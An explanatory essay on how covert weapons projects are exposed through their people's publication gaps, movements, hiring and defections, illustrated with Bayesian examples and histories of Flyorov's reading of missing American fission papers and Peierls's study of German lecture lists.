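# How people give away secret weapons projects: missing publications, recruitment and defectors

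## What a secret project's people can reveal

A covert weapons project is an effort to develop nuclear, biological or other arms that a government conceals from foreign states and usually from its own public. Other governments look for such projects with satellites, intercepted messages, air and soil samples, and records of what a country buys. They also look for personnel signals, which are evidence from how a project's people publish, move, get hired, travel or talk. As early as 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred an American bomb project from the disappearance of papers on nuclear fission. Recent proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the same kind of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work as one family of checks.

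People matter most as a source when the equipment is hard to detect. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten first-generation bombs a year puts out roughly 250 megawatts of heat, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number of bombs draws about 300 kilowatts and fits into 10,000 square metres, like many commercial buildings. Both estimates come from the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). Biological weapons programmes are even harder to identify from above because all their equipment has legitimate uses. For that reason, the US Office of Technology Assessment judged human sources vital in *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* (1993).

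### Why the people are hard to hide

Published instructions are not enough to build a weapon. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* recounts that Iranian technicians had plenty of information about centrifuges but lacked small pieces of practical knowledge, such as the need to wear gloves. They learned by trial and error, losing a number of machines and probably weeks of work. A state must either recruit people who already have such knowledge or train its own.

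A secret weapons project needs many people. The National Academies estimated that even a state with long experience of nuclear weapons would need at least several hundred people for a completely clandestine production programme. South Africa's secret programme, which built six bombs, reportedly employed 1,000 people in all but never more than 300 at once, so at least 700 had left by the time it ended. Storing finished weapons takes far fewer people, so evidence from personnel is more likely to expose production than a hidden stockpile.

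Most senior specialists did not start out in secret work. A microbiologist or reactor physicist with the right experience has usually written a thesis, published with colleagues and spoken at conferences. Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008) point out in *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs* that scientists generally need to publish to be recognised in their field. A government can stop new papers and talks when it hires someone, but it cannot withdraw what is already in print. An outsider can use public material alone (open-source intelligence) to list who in a country could do the work. A co-author network, a map of who has written papers with whom, shows which of them normally work together. The outsider can then spot later changes by comparing them with that record. A government can reduce the problem by hiring students before they have published anything, but their teachers have public careers of their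 own.

### Four kinds of signal

Publication silence means that open papers by a group or on a subject become fewer or stop when one would expect them to continue. It can suggest that a project exists and what it works on, but seldom where it is or how far it has got. Western analysts reportedly tracked academic honours and gaps in series of papers to judge which fields Soviet military biologists had entered. Moodie and colleagues suggest that analysts compare a government biodefence programme's publications with its staff, and ask why if it employs many scientists who publish little.

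*Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* rates publication tracking as potentially useful but unreliable. Much of the basic science is already in print, so a new project may have little research to suppress. Scientists in many developing countries publish little anyway, and the databases cover non-English papers poorly.

The best outward clue to a project's location is the movement of its people, including resignations, changes of workplace, and travel that starts or stops. If metallurgists, explosives experts and reactor physicists from several universities move to the same small town, it becomes a candidate site, and their mix of trades hints at the work. Scientists are easiest to watch at conferences. Moodie and colleagues suggest that analysts note which meetings scientists attend and whom they seek out there, and also look for groups that should be in contact but aren't.

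Recruitment can show what a project does, and the order of the hires can show roughly how far it has got. A laboratory that takes on aerosol specialists after years of hiring microbiologists may have moved from growing an agent to spreading it. *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs* proposes comparing the number of scientists in a defence establishment with the number a purely defensive programme would need, and looking at how many trained abroad. For banned AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that states could detect hiring through financial intelligence. Recruitment is hard to interpret, however, because a growing civilian industry hires the same people. Nearly every country now invests in biotechnology, so most of the hiring an analyst sees will have nothing to do with weapons.

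Disclosure, in which an insider tells what they know, is the only one of these signals that can reveal all at once that a project exists, where it is, what it does and how far it has got. The National Academies judged that one leak or defection among hundreds of staff could be enough to expose a programme. How long a project is likely to stay hidden depends on its disclosure rate, the chance that one insider reveals it in one year. Governments respond by screening staff and by dividing the work so that each person knows little of the whole. Dividing the work also lowers the quality of what leaks. *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* concluded from the United Nations inspections in Iraq that human sources can mislead when they lack direct knowledge or do not understand the technical details of what they describe.

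### Defectors, whistleblowers and spies in place

A defector is an insider who leaves the country or organisation and tells a foreign government what they know. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing to the public, an inspector or an authority, and may stay or leave. A spy in place secretly passes information to another state while working on the project. Intelligence services often use the wider term "agent", which the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* applies to anyone who does clandestine work under an intelligence organisation's direction without being its officer or employee.

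These differences affect how useful the evidence is. Spies still inside a project can answer follow-up questions and report changes as they happen, which makes them the best source on its progress. The Soviet Union learned the outline and many technical details of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, from people connected with it. A defector's knowledge ends on the day they leave. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, made the general point in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) that evidence about what a government is doing now loses value with time, because governments make new decisions. Defectors can answer questions for months, but they depend on their hosts for shelter, and some will have a motive to exaggerate the importance of what they know. The host government may keep what it learns secret for years. A whistleblower who goes public lets everyone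 test the claim but also warns the people running the project.

The categories can overlap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, considers letting states pay whistleblowers and concedes that this may look like paying citizens to defect. Some disclosures fit none of the three types. An employee may accidentally give a project away in an interview with inspectors, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes this from whistleblowing because it is unintentional. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, already uses confidential interviews to follow up possible violations. The National Academies also discuss "societal verification", in which states pass laws that require citizens to report forbidden work and protect those who do.

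### How much a signal is worth

Silence, movement and recruitment all have innocent explanations. Scientists stop publishing because they retire, lose a grant or join a company. To weigh such a signal an analyst needs two quantities. The base rate is how common secret projects are before anyone considers the signal. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if there is a project than if there is none. Zlotnick gives the rule for combining them, which is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

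revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 research institutes house a secret project, and that scientists fall silent at 80% of institutes with a project and at 10% of those without. Eight institutes with a project and 99 without one then go silent, so the probability that a silent institute houses a project is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. In terms of odds, silence is eight times as likely at an institute with a project as at one without. This likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds of a project from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99.

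Richards Heuer's CIA textbook *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes the base-rate fallacy in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. In its example, a pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him, in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The chance that the attacker was Cambodian is only 41%, but many people would guess a figure near 80% because they overlook how few of the fighters are Cambodian.

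In the institute example, false alarms weaken the evidence more than missed projects do. If every secret project caused silence, instead of four in five, the chance that a silent institute had a project would rise only from 7.5% to about 9%. If innocent institutes went silent 40% of the time instead of 10%, it would fall to 2%. An analyst therefore learns more from studying why ordinary scientists stop publishing than from collecting more examples of secret projects that went quiet. The base rate matters as much, and it is usually a guess. If the analyst had started from a 10% chance of a project, silence alone would have raised it to 47%.

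Suppose that a second signal, a burst of specialist hiring, occurs at 50% of institutes with a project and 5% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 10. For a silent institute that also shows this hiring, the chance of a project rises to about 45% (odds of 80 to 99). About 4 of the 8 silent institutes with a project would show the hiring, as would about 5 of the 99 silent ones without.

That multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that silent institutes are no more likely than others to hire in this way, both among institutes with a project and among those without one. A common cause breaks this condition. Suppose that 40 of the 99 silent institutes without a project went quiet because a company bought them, and that the new owners, who keep their research confidential, also hired specialists. At least 40 institutes without a project then show both signals, against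 4 with one, so the chance that an institute showing both has a project is at most 4 in 44, or about 9%. Hiring alone still has a likelihood ratio of 10, but it adds almost nothing once the analyst knows about the silence.

Reports that share a source do similar harm. If an exile group reports that an institute has gone quiet, and a newspaper then reports a hiring drive there, citing the same exiles, the second story may only repeat what the exiles already believed. In the worst case, the second story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 7.5%. If the exiles made up both stories, even 7.5% is too high. Heuer warns in another chapter, *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, that many related reports may be no more informative than one, but that their agreement still makes analysts more confident.

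Double counting can also begin with the choice of whom to watch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes agencies that first pick out the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work and then search among them. This sensibly raises the base rate. But if an institute is on the list because its scientists stopped publishing, the analyst has already counted that evidence and cannot multiply by 8 for it again.

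A 7.5% chance, or even a 45% chance, is a poor basis for accusing a government, but it may be ample reason to order a satellite pass or request an interview. Moodie and colleagues defend their indicators on similar grounds, arguing that none has to supply proof, only enough concern to justify a closer look.

### When no signal appears

In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) uses this as an example of an error, because if sabotage would have strengthened suspicion of them, its absence has to weaken that suspicion, at least a little.

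Inferring a weapons project from missing papers can look like Warren's reasoning. The inference is sound only if the analyst would have counted continued publication as evidence against a project. In the example above, 2 of the 10 institutes with a project keep publishing, as do 891 of the 990 without one. An institute that still publishes therefore has about a 0.2% chance of having a project, down from 1%.

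The estimate falls that far only if somebody was reading the journals. If there was only a one in four chance that anyone would have noticed a silence, the lack of any report lowers the estimate from 1% to about 0.8%, and if nobody was looking, it stays at 1%. Even people who were looking could miss a project where scientists rarely publish or the databases leave out their journals, because the record might not noticeably change. An analyst who finds no change in such a record has learned very little.

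## The missing fission papers, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two, which they called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. By the summer of 1940 American physicists had largely stopped publishing their findings on fission. They did so on their own initiative, while their government was still spending almost nothing on the subject.

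### How physicists stopped publishing

The campaign for secrecy began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and disliked the idea of secrecy. When Szilard raised the idea again in New York in 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it cautious to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it cautious to assume that it would work.

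On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a fission group in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and promised to cable if the New York physicists agreed to stop publishing. Fermi's letter to Joliot two days later did not mention secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, so Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers back.

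At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist working with Szilard, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr, who doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, went along with it. A group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium promised to cooperate, and Szilard's circle brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

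Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot still decided to publish. Weart found several other reasons in the French physicists' recollections. They believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia University group. They also feared losing funding for nuclear power research, and did not think that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay secret from Germany and the Soviet Union. The American government's official account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the French cable refers to the news report.

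The next French paper appeared on 22 April 1939 and estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and the paper may also have prompted letters to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

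After war broke out in September, French, German and British physicists stopped publishing on fission. Americans carried on, although in February 1940 Szilard withheld a long calculation of how a nuclear reactor might work. He also pressed Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

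A gap in the arrangement for withholding fission papers let the *Physical Review* publish a letter on 15 June 1940 by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not seen what their work had to do with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded the National Research Council, a body of American scientists, to set up a censorship committee, and he ran its uranium section. Under this voluntary scheme, journal editors sent Breit doubtful papers. He usually circulated them to the other members, then told the editors whether to print them. He expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. According to Weart, it took Breit only a few weeks to impose total censorship on American fission research,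 though his committee still passed papers that it judged harmless.

The discovery of plutonium was among the results withheld. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues submitted one letter in January 1941 and a second, confirming the new element, in March. Both appeared in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024) describes the correspondence in which Tate listed 18 letters and articles that their authors had held back during the war and that he was preparing to release.

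### What Flyorov saw

Georgy Flyorov worked at the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute under Igor Kurchatov, who later became the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, a process called spontaneous fission. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes how Kurchatov made them repeat the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause.

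Other physicists would normally try to repeat a discovery like this. According to a passage reproduced on the bookseller Ptak's blog, the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. This is thin evidence. Ptak suggests a simpler explanation, that American physicists didn't reply because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany. Breit's committee also began work within weeks of the discovery, so any American follow-up paper would probably have gone to the committee first.

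Flyorov was interested in a bomb before he noticed that papers were missing. After the German invasion he joined the army and was sent on an air force course. At the end of 1941 he got leave to visit Kazan, where his institute had moved, and gave a talk there on the military use of nuclear energy. The institute's director, Abram Ioffe, and the rest of the audience reacted coolly. According to a 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, it was after these first failures that Flyorov noticed American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there was a secret project and became more determined. He was already looking for reasons to restart the work by then, although in the popular version, such as the one told by Scientific Russia in *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he comes across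 some foreign magazines by chance and works out the secret from them.

Flyorov first wrote to Kurchatov, who had missed the Kazan talk. In *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (2013), a history published by Flyorov's old institute, Dyakov and Gurevich write that his proposals included a sketch of an atomic bomb. Kurchatov later used the design in one of his first reports to the government.

Flyorov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science under the State Defence Committee, the small group around Stalin that ran the war. The historian G. A. Goncharov quotes a letter in which Flyorov argues that the first state to build a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. Flyorov asks for research to resume on a larger scale than before the war, to make up for half a year of idleness. This suggests that he wrote the letter around the start of 1942, six months after the invasion.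 The Russian Academy of Sciences archive, in *Атомная эра* ("The atomic era"), dates his appeals to Kaftanov, Stalin and Stalin's secretary to the spring and summer of 1942, so there may have been more than one letter. Kaftanov confirmed that he received at least one.

In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging him to set up a nuclear research programme. This is the most famous of his letters and the hardest to trace. Dyakov and Gurevich write that the content of his letters to the government is well known, but nobody has established what happened to the originals.

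Vitaly Khlopin, head of the Radium Institute and of the Academy's uranium commission, also noticed the missing papers, but unlike Flyorov he did not see them as a reason to start a bomb programme. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether nuclear energy had any practical use. Khlopin replied that foreign publications on the subject had almost ceased over the past year. As quoted in *Атомная эра*, he thought this was the only reason to believe that other countries considered the work important and were conducting it "in secret". He judged a weapon very unlikely during the current war, but asked military intelligence to send him any information it obtained.

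### Other explanations for the silence

The war was shrinking physics journals in general. Smyth reports that war work absorbed most American physicists and cut the number of papers sent to Breit's committee almost to nothing. An undated wartime item in TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new, non-secret research, and that other journals were getting thinner. An analyst who counted only fission papers in 1942 could not have told whether the missing authors were building a bomb, working on radar or serving in the navy.

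Timing is better evidence. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, but fission papers began to disappear earlier. Accounts differ on when. Dyakov and Gurevich say the middle of 1940, and Kovalchuk and colleagues say the end of that year. An American textbook introduction of 1946, quoted in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, says that free nuclear research "ceased abruptly in 1941". Some variation is likely because journals take months to print and Breit let harmless papers through. But general mobilisation does not easily explain an early decline in papers on this subject in a neutral country.

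A specialist who noticed that an expected follow-up paper was missing had better evidence of secrecy than one who noticed only that a journal had become thinner. In June 1940, McMillan and Abelson announced a new element, neptunium, from a laboratory with one of the world's best machines for making more. Chemists would want to know what it decayed into. The answer was plutonium, a discovery that would win a Nobel Prize, but Tate was holding it unpublished in his files. Flyorov, who had co-discovered spontaneous fission, was similarly well placed to notice that nobody had followed up that work.

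The same TIME item announced that American scientific publications were under voluntary censorship and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, so a Soviet reader of that page would have had less to infer. But Breit's parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, so the announcement alone did not show that uranium mattered more than anything else.

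Physicists censored themselves as a precaution, before there was a large American project. When Breit began, the army and navy had allotted $6,000 to uranium research. The first contract under the new defence research committee, for $40,000, came in November 1940. A year later the total approved for uranium was about $300,000, against several million dollars for radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone. The government decided to push the work harder only in late 1941. A reader who deduced a great American bomb programme from the journals of 1940 would therefore have been wrong. Flyorov was right partly because he wrote in 1942, after that decision. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the Manhattan Project to the summer of 1940, which fits the silence in the journals much better than it fits the spending Smyth recorded.

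As a further check, the table compares the four main countries. By early 1942 physicists in all four had reason to publish little or nothing on fission, but their governments were doing very different things. The table draws on Weart, on Smyth, and on Holloway's account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

| Country | Why publication fell | Bomb work in early 1942 |
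|---|---|---|
| United States | Breit's committee from mid-1940, and war work | Expanding after a decision in late 1941 |
| Britain | Physicists withheld papers from September 1939 | Under way, after a decision in late summer 1941 to build a bomb |
| Germany | Physicists withheld papers from September 1939 | Research, with no commitment to build a bomb |
| Soviet Union | The German invasion interrupted research in June 1941 | Almost none |

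The Soviet Union is the clearest example of how missing papers could raise a false alarm. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton sent a journal the second part of a review of fission research, including a good estimate of critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosion. This second part was not published until 1983. An American who reasoned, as Flyorov had, that missing papers pointed to secret work would have suspected a Soviet bomb project when nuclear research there had practically stopped.

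German physicists could also see that American journals were publishing fewer papers on fission, but if they noticed, it did not lead them to expect a bomb. When the BBC reported the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known scientist in the German programme, at first suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. He changed his mind after a fuller bulletin that evening. Holloway tells the story from transcripts of conversations among ten captured scientists, whom the British secretly recorded in an English country house. Like Khlopin, Heisenberg could have believed that Americans were studying uranium without believing that they could make a weapon from it in time. Missing papers are evidence that somebody thinks a subject is important, but they give almost no indication of whether the work will succeed.

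### The spies and the captured notebook

By the autumn of 1941, Moscow had much better evidence than missing papers. In July, a British government committee known as MAUD had concluded that a bomb was feasible. By Holloway's account, the committee reported that a weapon would take about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and two to three years. Missing papers could not have revealed the quantity, the method or the timetable. A Soviet agent in London passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October. Holloway identifies the agent as John Cairncross, one of the five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union.

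The Soviet leadership did nothing for months with the information from the Cambridge spies. German armies were approaching Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not stop them. Lavrentiy Beria, head of the Soviet security police, also suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. The journals could have helped him judge it, since a false report planted in London would not explain why physicists in the United States had stopped publishing their discoveries about fission.

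Builo (2018), in *Тайна «атомной тетради»* ("The secret of the 'atomic notebook'"), found that Beria's staff drafted a memorandum to Stalin on the intelligence in March 1942, but that Beria sent it only on 6 October. By then Stalin had ordered research to resume. The memorandum therefore cannot have caused the order, though Beria may have told Stalin something in person.

Kaftanov had a source of his own, a notebook taken from a German officer. Colonel Ilya Starinov, who ran sabotage operations on the southern front, described it in a letter to Builo's father in the 1970s. In his account, soldiers captured the notebook, which was thick and full of formulas and diagrams, during a raid on the coast of the Sea of Azov on the night of 23 February 1942. University teachers in Rostov read it for him. He then passed it to Kaftanov's office, where the chemist Stepan Balezin concluded that it contained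 realistic ideas about the military use of nuclear energy.

Builo treats the notebook as the trigger for the Soviet project, but its importance is less well supported than its existence. Accounts of its capture differ. Kaftanov remembered that Ukrainian partisans had taken it from an officer they killed, and that Starinov brought it in April. In recent television versions, a naval officer captures it. A security police report written four days after the raid does not mention a notebook. A later book identifies the owner as a German nuclear physicist, but nobody has explained what he was doing near the front, and the notebook's full contents are unknown.

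In August 1942, military intelligence sent Kaftanov further material. He and Ioffe wrote to the State Defence Committee proposing a research centre for nuclear weapons. By Kaftanov's account, the state planning agency and other departments objected, and Stalin paced his office before deciding in favour. The order of 28 September, which Ioffe drafted according to Holloway, required the Academy of Sciences to resume research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

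The resulting project was small. Its laboratory had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff, and Stalin began a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Any influence Flyorov had was on a decision to find out whether a bomb was possible.

### How much the letters mattered

Soviet histories long credited Flyorov's letter to Stalin with starting the bomb project. According to Builo, the official view was that Soviet scientists had then built the bomb entirely on their own. This left out the spies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, accounts began to emphasise the spies instead, partly because the intelligence service opened its files first. In 1994 the editors introducing a memoir by the physicist Yakov Terletsky, *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки* ("The Copenhagen operation of Soviet intelligence"), complained that documents on the physicists' and engineers' work were still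 in closed archives.

Holloway stresses both the strength of Soviet physics before the war and the value of the intelligence. In his 2018 account of how the order came about, the British report arrived first and had no effect, then Stalin heard of German work on a bomb, and Ioffe drafted the order. Flyorov's letter plays no part in that account. The 1995 reviewer of Holloway's book doubted that the letter would have made a difference by itself, and thought Stalin took the matter seriously because of the intelligence, including reports of a German project.

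The Russian histories based on institutional archives differ mainly in emphasis. *Атомная эра* gives Flyorov and Ioffe a share of the credit alongside intelligence. Dyakov and Gurevich single out Flyorov's initiative but admit they know little about what happened to his letters. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the leadership listened to a number of scientists whom intelligence supported, and leave the letters out of their account of the decision. All these authors work for institutions with a stake in the story, and the intelligence service that released its files first also had a stake in it.

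An earlier appeal shows how little a letter could do without other evidence. In October 1940 Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, physicists in Kharkov, applied for a secret patent on a uranium bomb. In February 1941 Maslov wrote to the defence commissar to argue for a military uranium programme. The government made no decision. That April the Radium Institute advised that practical use of nuclear energy was "a more or less distant prospect". Shpinel's *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* (2002) maintains that accepting the proposals could have started the work two years sooner. Maslov had a technical case but could not point to signs of a foreign bomb project. By September 1942 officials had Flyorov's argument from the journals, reports from spies and probably a German notebook, all of which suggested that other countries were at work. Because so much else had changed, the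 comparison cannot isolate Flyorov's contribution.

The best evidence for Flyorov's influence comes from Kaftanov. In recollections that a Soviet magazine published in 1985, he said that Flyorov's warning and the intelligence material together moved him to approach Ioffe. Kaftanov had played a leading part in the events he described, and by Starinov's account he got the notebook's history wrong. But he was the official who took the proposal forward, and he was unusually receptive because he had visited Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin, where fission was discovered, during the Nazi-Soviet pact. There is also some sign that officials were taking the physicists seriously before the order. On 5 June 1942 a government commission agreed to recall Flyorov and other physicists from the army, and by 20 August he was back on the institute's staff. Scientific Russia's account puts his return in 1943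 and credits intelligence.

Flyorov probably helped to persuade Kaftanov, but there is little evidence that his letter persuaded Stalin. He had not seen the spy reports, so his reading of the journals gave officials an independent argument to consider alongside them, but it could not replace them. Kurchatov learned from the stolen British report, which he read in the autumn of 1942, that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and he told the government so.

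### Results hidden, interest revealed

The censors kept valuable results from other countries. German physicists measured the absorption of neutrons in carbon later in 1940, got too high a figure and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, since the French physicists who escaped to Britain were committed to deuterium too, and the British followed them. It came too late to hide everything. Zeldovich and Khariton based their estimate of critical mass on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. Peierls was a German refugee in Britain who later searched German lecture lists for signs of a bomb project.

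The censors could not hide that fission mattered to them. Szilard's 1939 cable had offered scientists a way to keep their claim to a discovery while delaying publication, but it did not address what a foreign reader would infer from the missing papers. To hide the gap as well, the censors would have had to keep up a believable supply of harmless fission papers, with the usual authors and the usual replies to other people's work. Breit's committee did let some papers through, but by May 1942 there were so few that Khlopin, who did not believe in the bomb himself, could tell that someone else was taking it seriously.

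## Following German scientists, 1941 to the 1950s

Following individual scientists offered a way to find out how many people a government had put to work on fission, which missing papers could not show. British and American intelligence tried this twice in the 1940s, both times with Germans. During the war, the refugee physicist Rudolf Peierls correctly concluded from printed sources that Germany had no large bomb project. After the war, Britain and the United States followed German scientists who had gone to the Soviet Union. They located the main groups and learned what most of them were working on, but the CIA's most likely date for a Soviet bomb was almost four years too late.

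### Peierls and the lecture lists

In an interview that the American Institute of Physics has put online, Peierls recalled that British intelligence asked him "quite early on", through an intermediary, how to find out what Germany was doing about atomic energy. He suggested checking whether the people most likely to be involved were away from their universities and whether they had a lot of visitors. He wrote down a list that began with Werner Heisenberg. British intelligence replied that Heisenberg was a peculiar choice, because he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and there was no record of his ever leaving Britain.

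Peierls was horrified. He said the service improved once it had a better man in charge, but he decided to do some intelligence work of his own from publications.

Peierls started with the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a journal that each semester listed the physics lectures at every German university. He thought nobody could fake such a list, because announcing lectures by someone who wasn't giving them would attract attention locally. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because so many physicists there had left for war work, on atomic energy and other things.

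Peierls learned from the comparison with Britain and America what a large programme does to a country's physics departments. Full lecture halls were hard to reconcile with any crash programme that needed physicists. They were therefore stronger evidence against a bomb project than empty halls would have been for one, since radar work could have emptied the halls just as easily.

Peierls then looked for exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing. A student at Leipzig, Heisenberg's university, published a paper that was obviously a thesis. Its subject would have interested Heisenberg, but the student thanked another professor, Friedrich Hund, for his help. Peierls inferred that Heisenberg was either away or too busy. Heisenberg did give a very formal lecture in Vienna, but it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something".

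These clues are not fully independent, because a long illness would also have kept Heisenberg off the lecture list and sent his student to Hund. They mattered because Peierls already thought Heisenberg was the most likely leader of a German project.

His last source was the *Physikalische Berichte*, which printed short summaries of other people's papers. Peierls noted who was summarising work on nuclear physics and on isotope separation, the process of extracting the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. One of these reviewers was Karl Wirtz. This method could work even after German physicists stopped publishing their fission results, because a specialist who kept quiet about his research might still review foreign papers.

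Peierls used all this to list the people who were probably involved, and he got the impression that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program". He did by hand the kind of comparison that analysts now do with software.

He said he had not found everybody, but the two Germans he named in the interview, Heisenberg and Wirtz, had both worked on fission. Walker (2014), in *Eine Waffenschmiede* ("A weapons forge"), describes how the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war as the centre of its fission research. Heisenberg was an adviser there and became director in 1942. He and Wirtz were among those who worked on reactors and isotope separation, knowing that both could lead to a bomb.

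The method was better at finding academics than at finding other scientists. University lecture lists were a poor way to find Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who was the institute's first wartime director, and would not have shown the chemists at the Auer Company near Berlin, who made the project's uranium metal. A government could have hidden a small project from Peierls by relying on army and industrial staff. A project on the American scale would have been harder to hide because it would have needed university physicists too.

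### How the Alsos mission checked the conclusion

British intelligence reached much the same view by the end of 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, says this was because the British could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no attempt to build industrial plants on the scale that a wartime bomb would require. They also had a spy, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at the scientific publisher Springer. Wellerstein does not mention the lecture lists, so it is unclear how much Peierls's work contributed.

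The Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, checked the earlier assessment. They seized documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one within a reasonable time. He remained unsure until further searches confirmed it in the spring of 1945. The Germans had been trying to finish an experimental reactor, which, according to a later account by the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt, was only just short of a chain reaction. Goudsmit called the whole effort "small-time stuff", which is close to Peierls's "mild work".

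Alsos also found the reason, which lecture lists could not have shown. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) summarises Walker's explanation that Nazi officials and German scientists believed nobody could develop a bomb in time for a war they expected to win quickly. Most historians thought the secretly recorded conversations of the captured physicists confirmed this. If the Germans had changed their minds, Peierls's finding would have become outdated, and he would not have noticed until he saw another semester's list.

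### Why the fear of a German bomb lasted

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In a memo that June, Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein points out that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project. He assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and had started earlier. He also used the memo to argue for speeding up his own work. Around then, German officials were deciding that the bomb no longer deserved priority.

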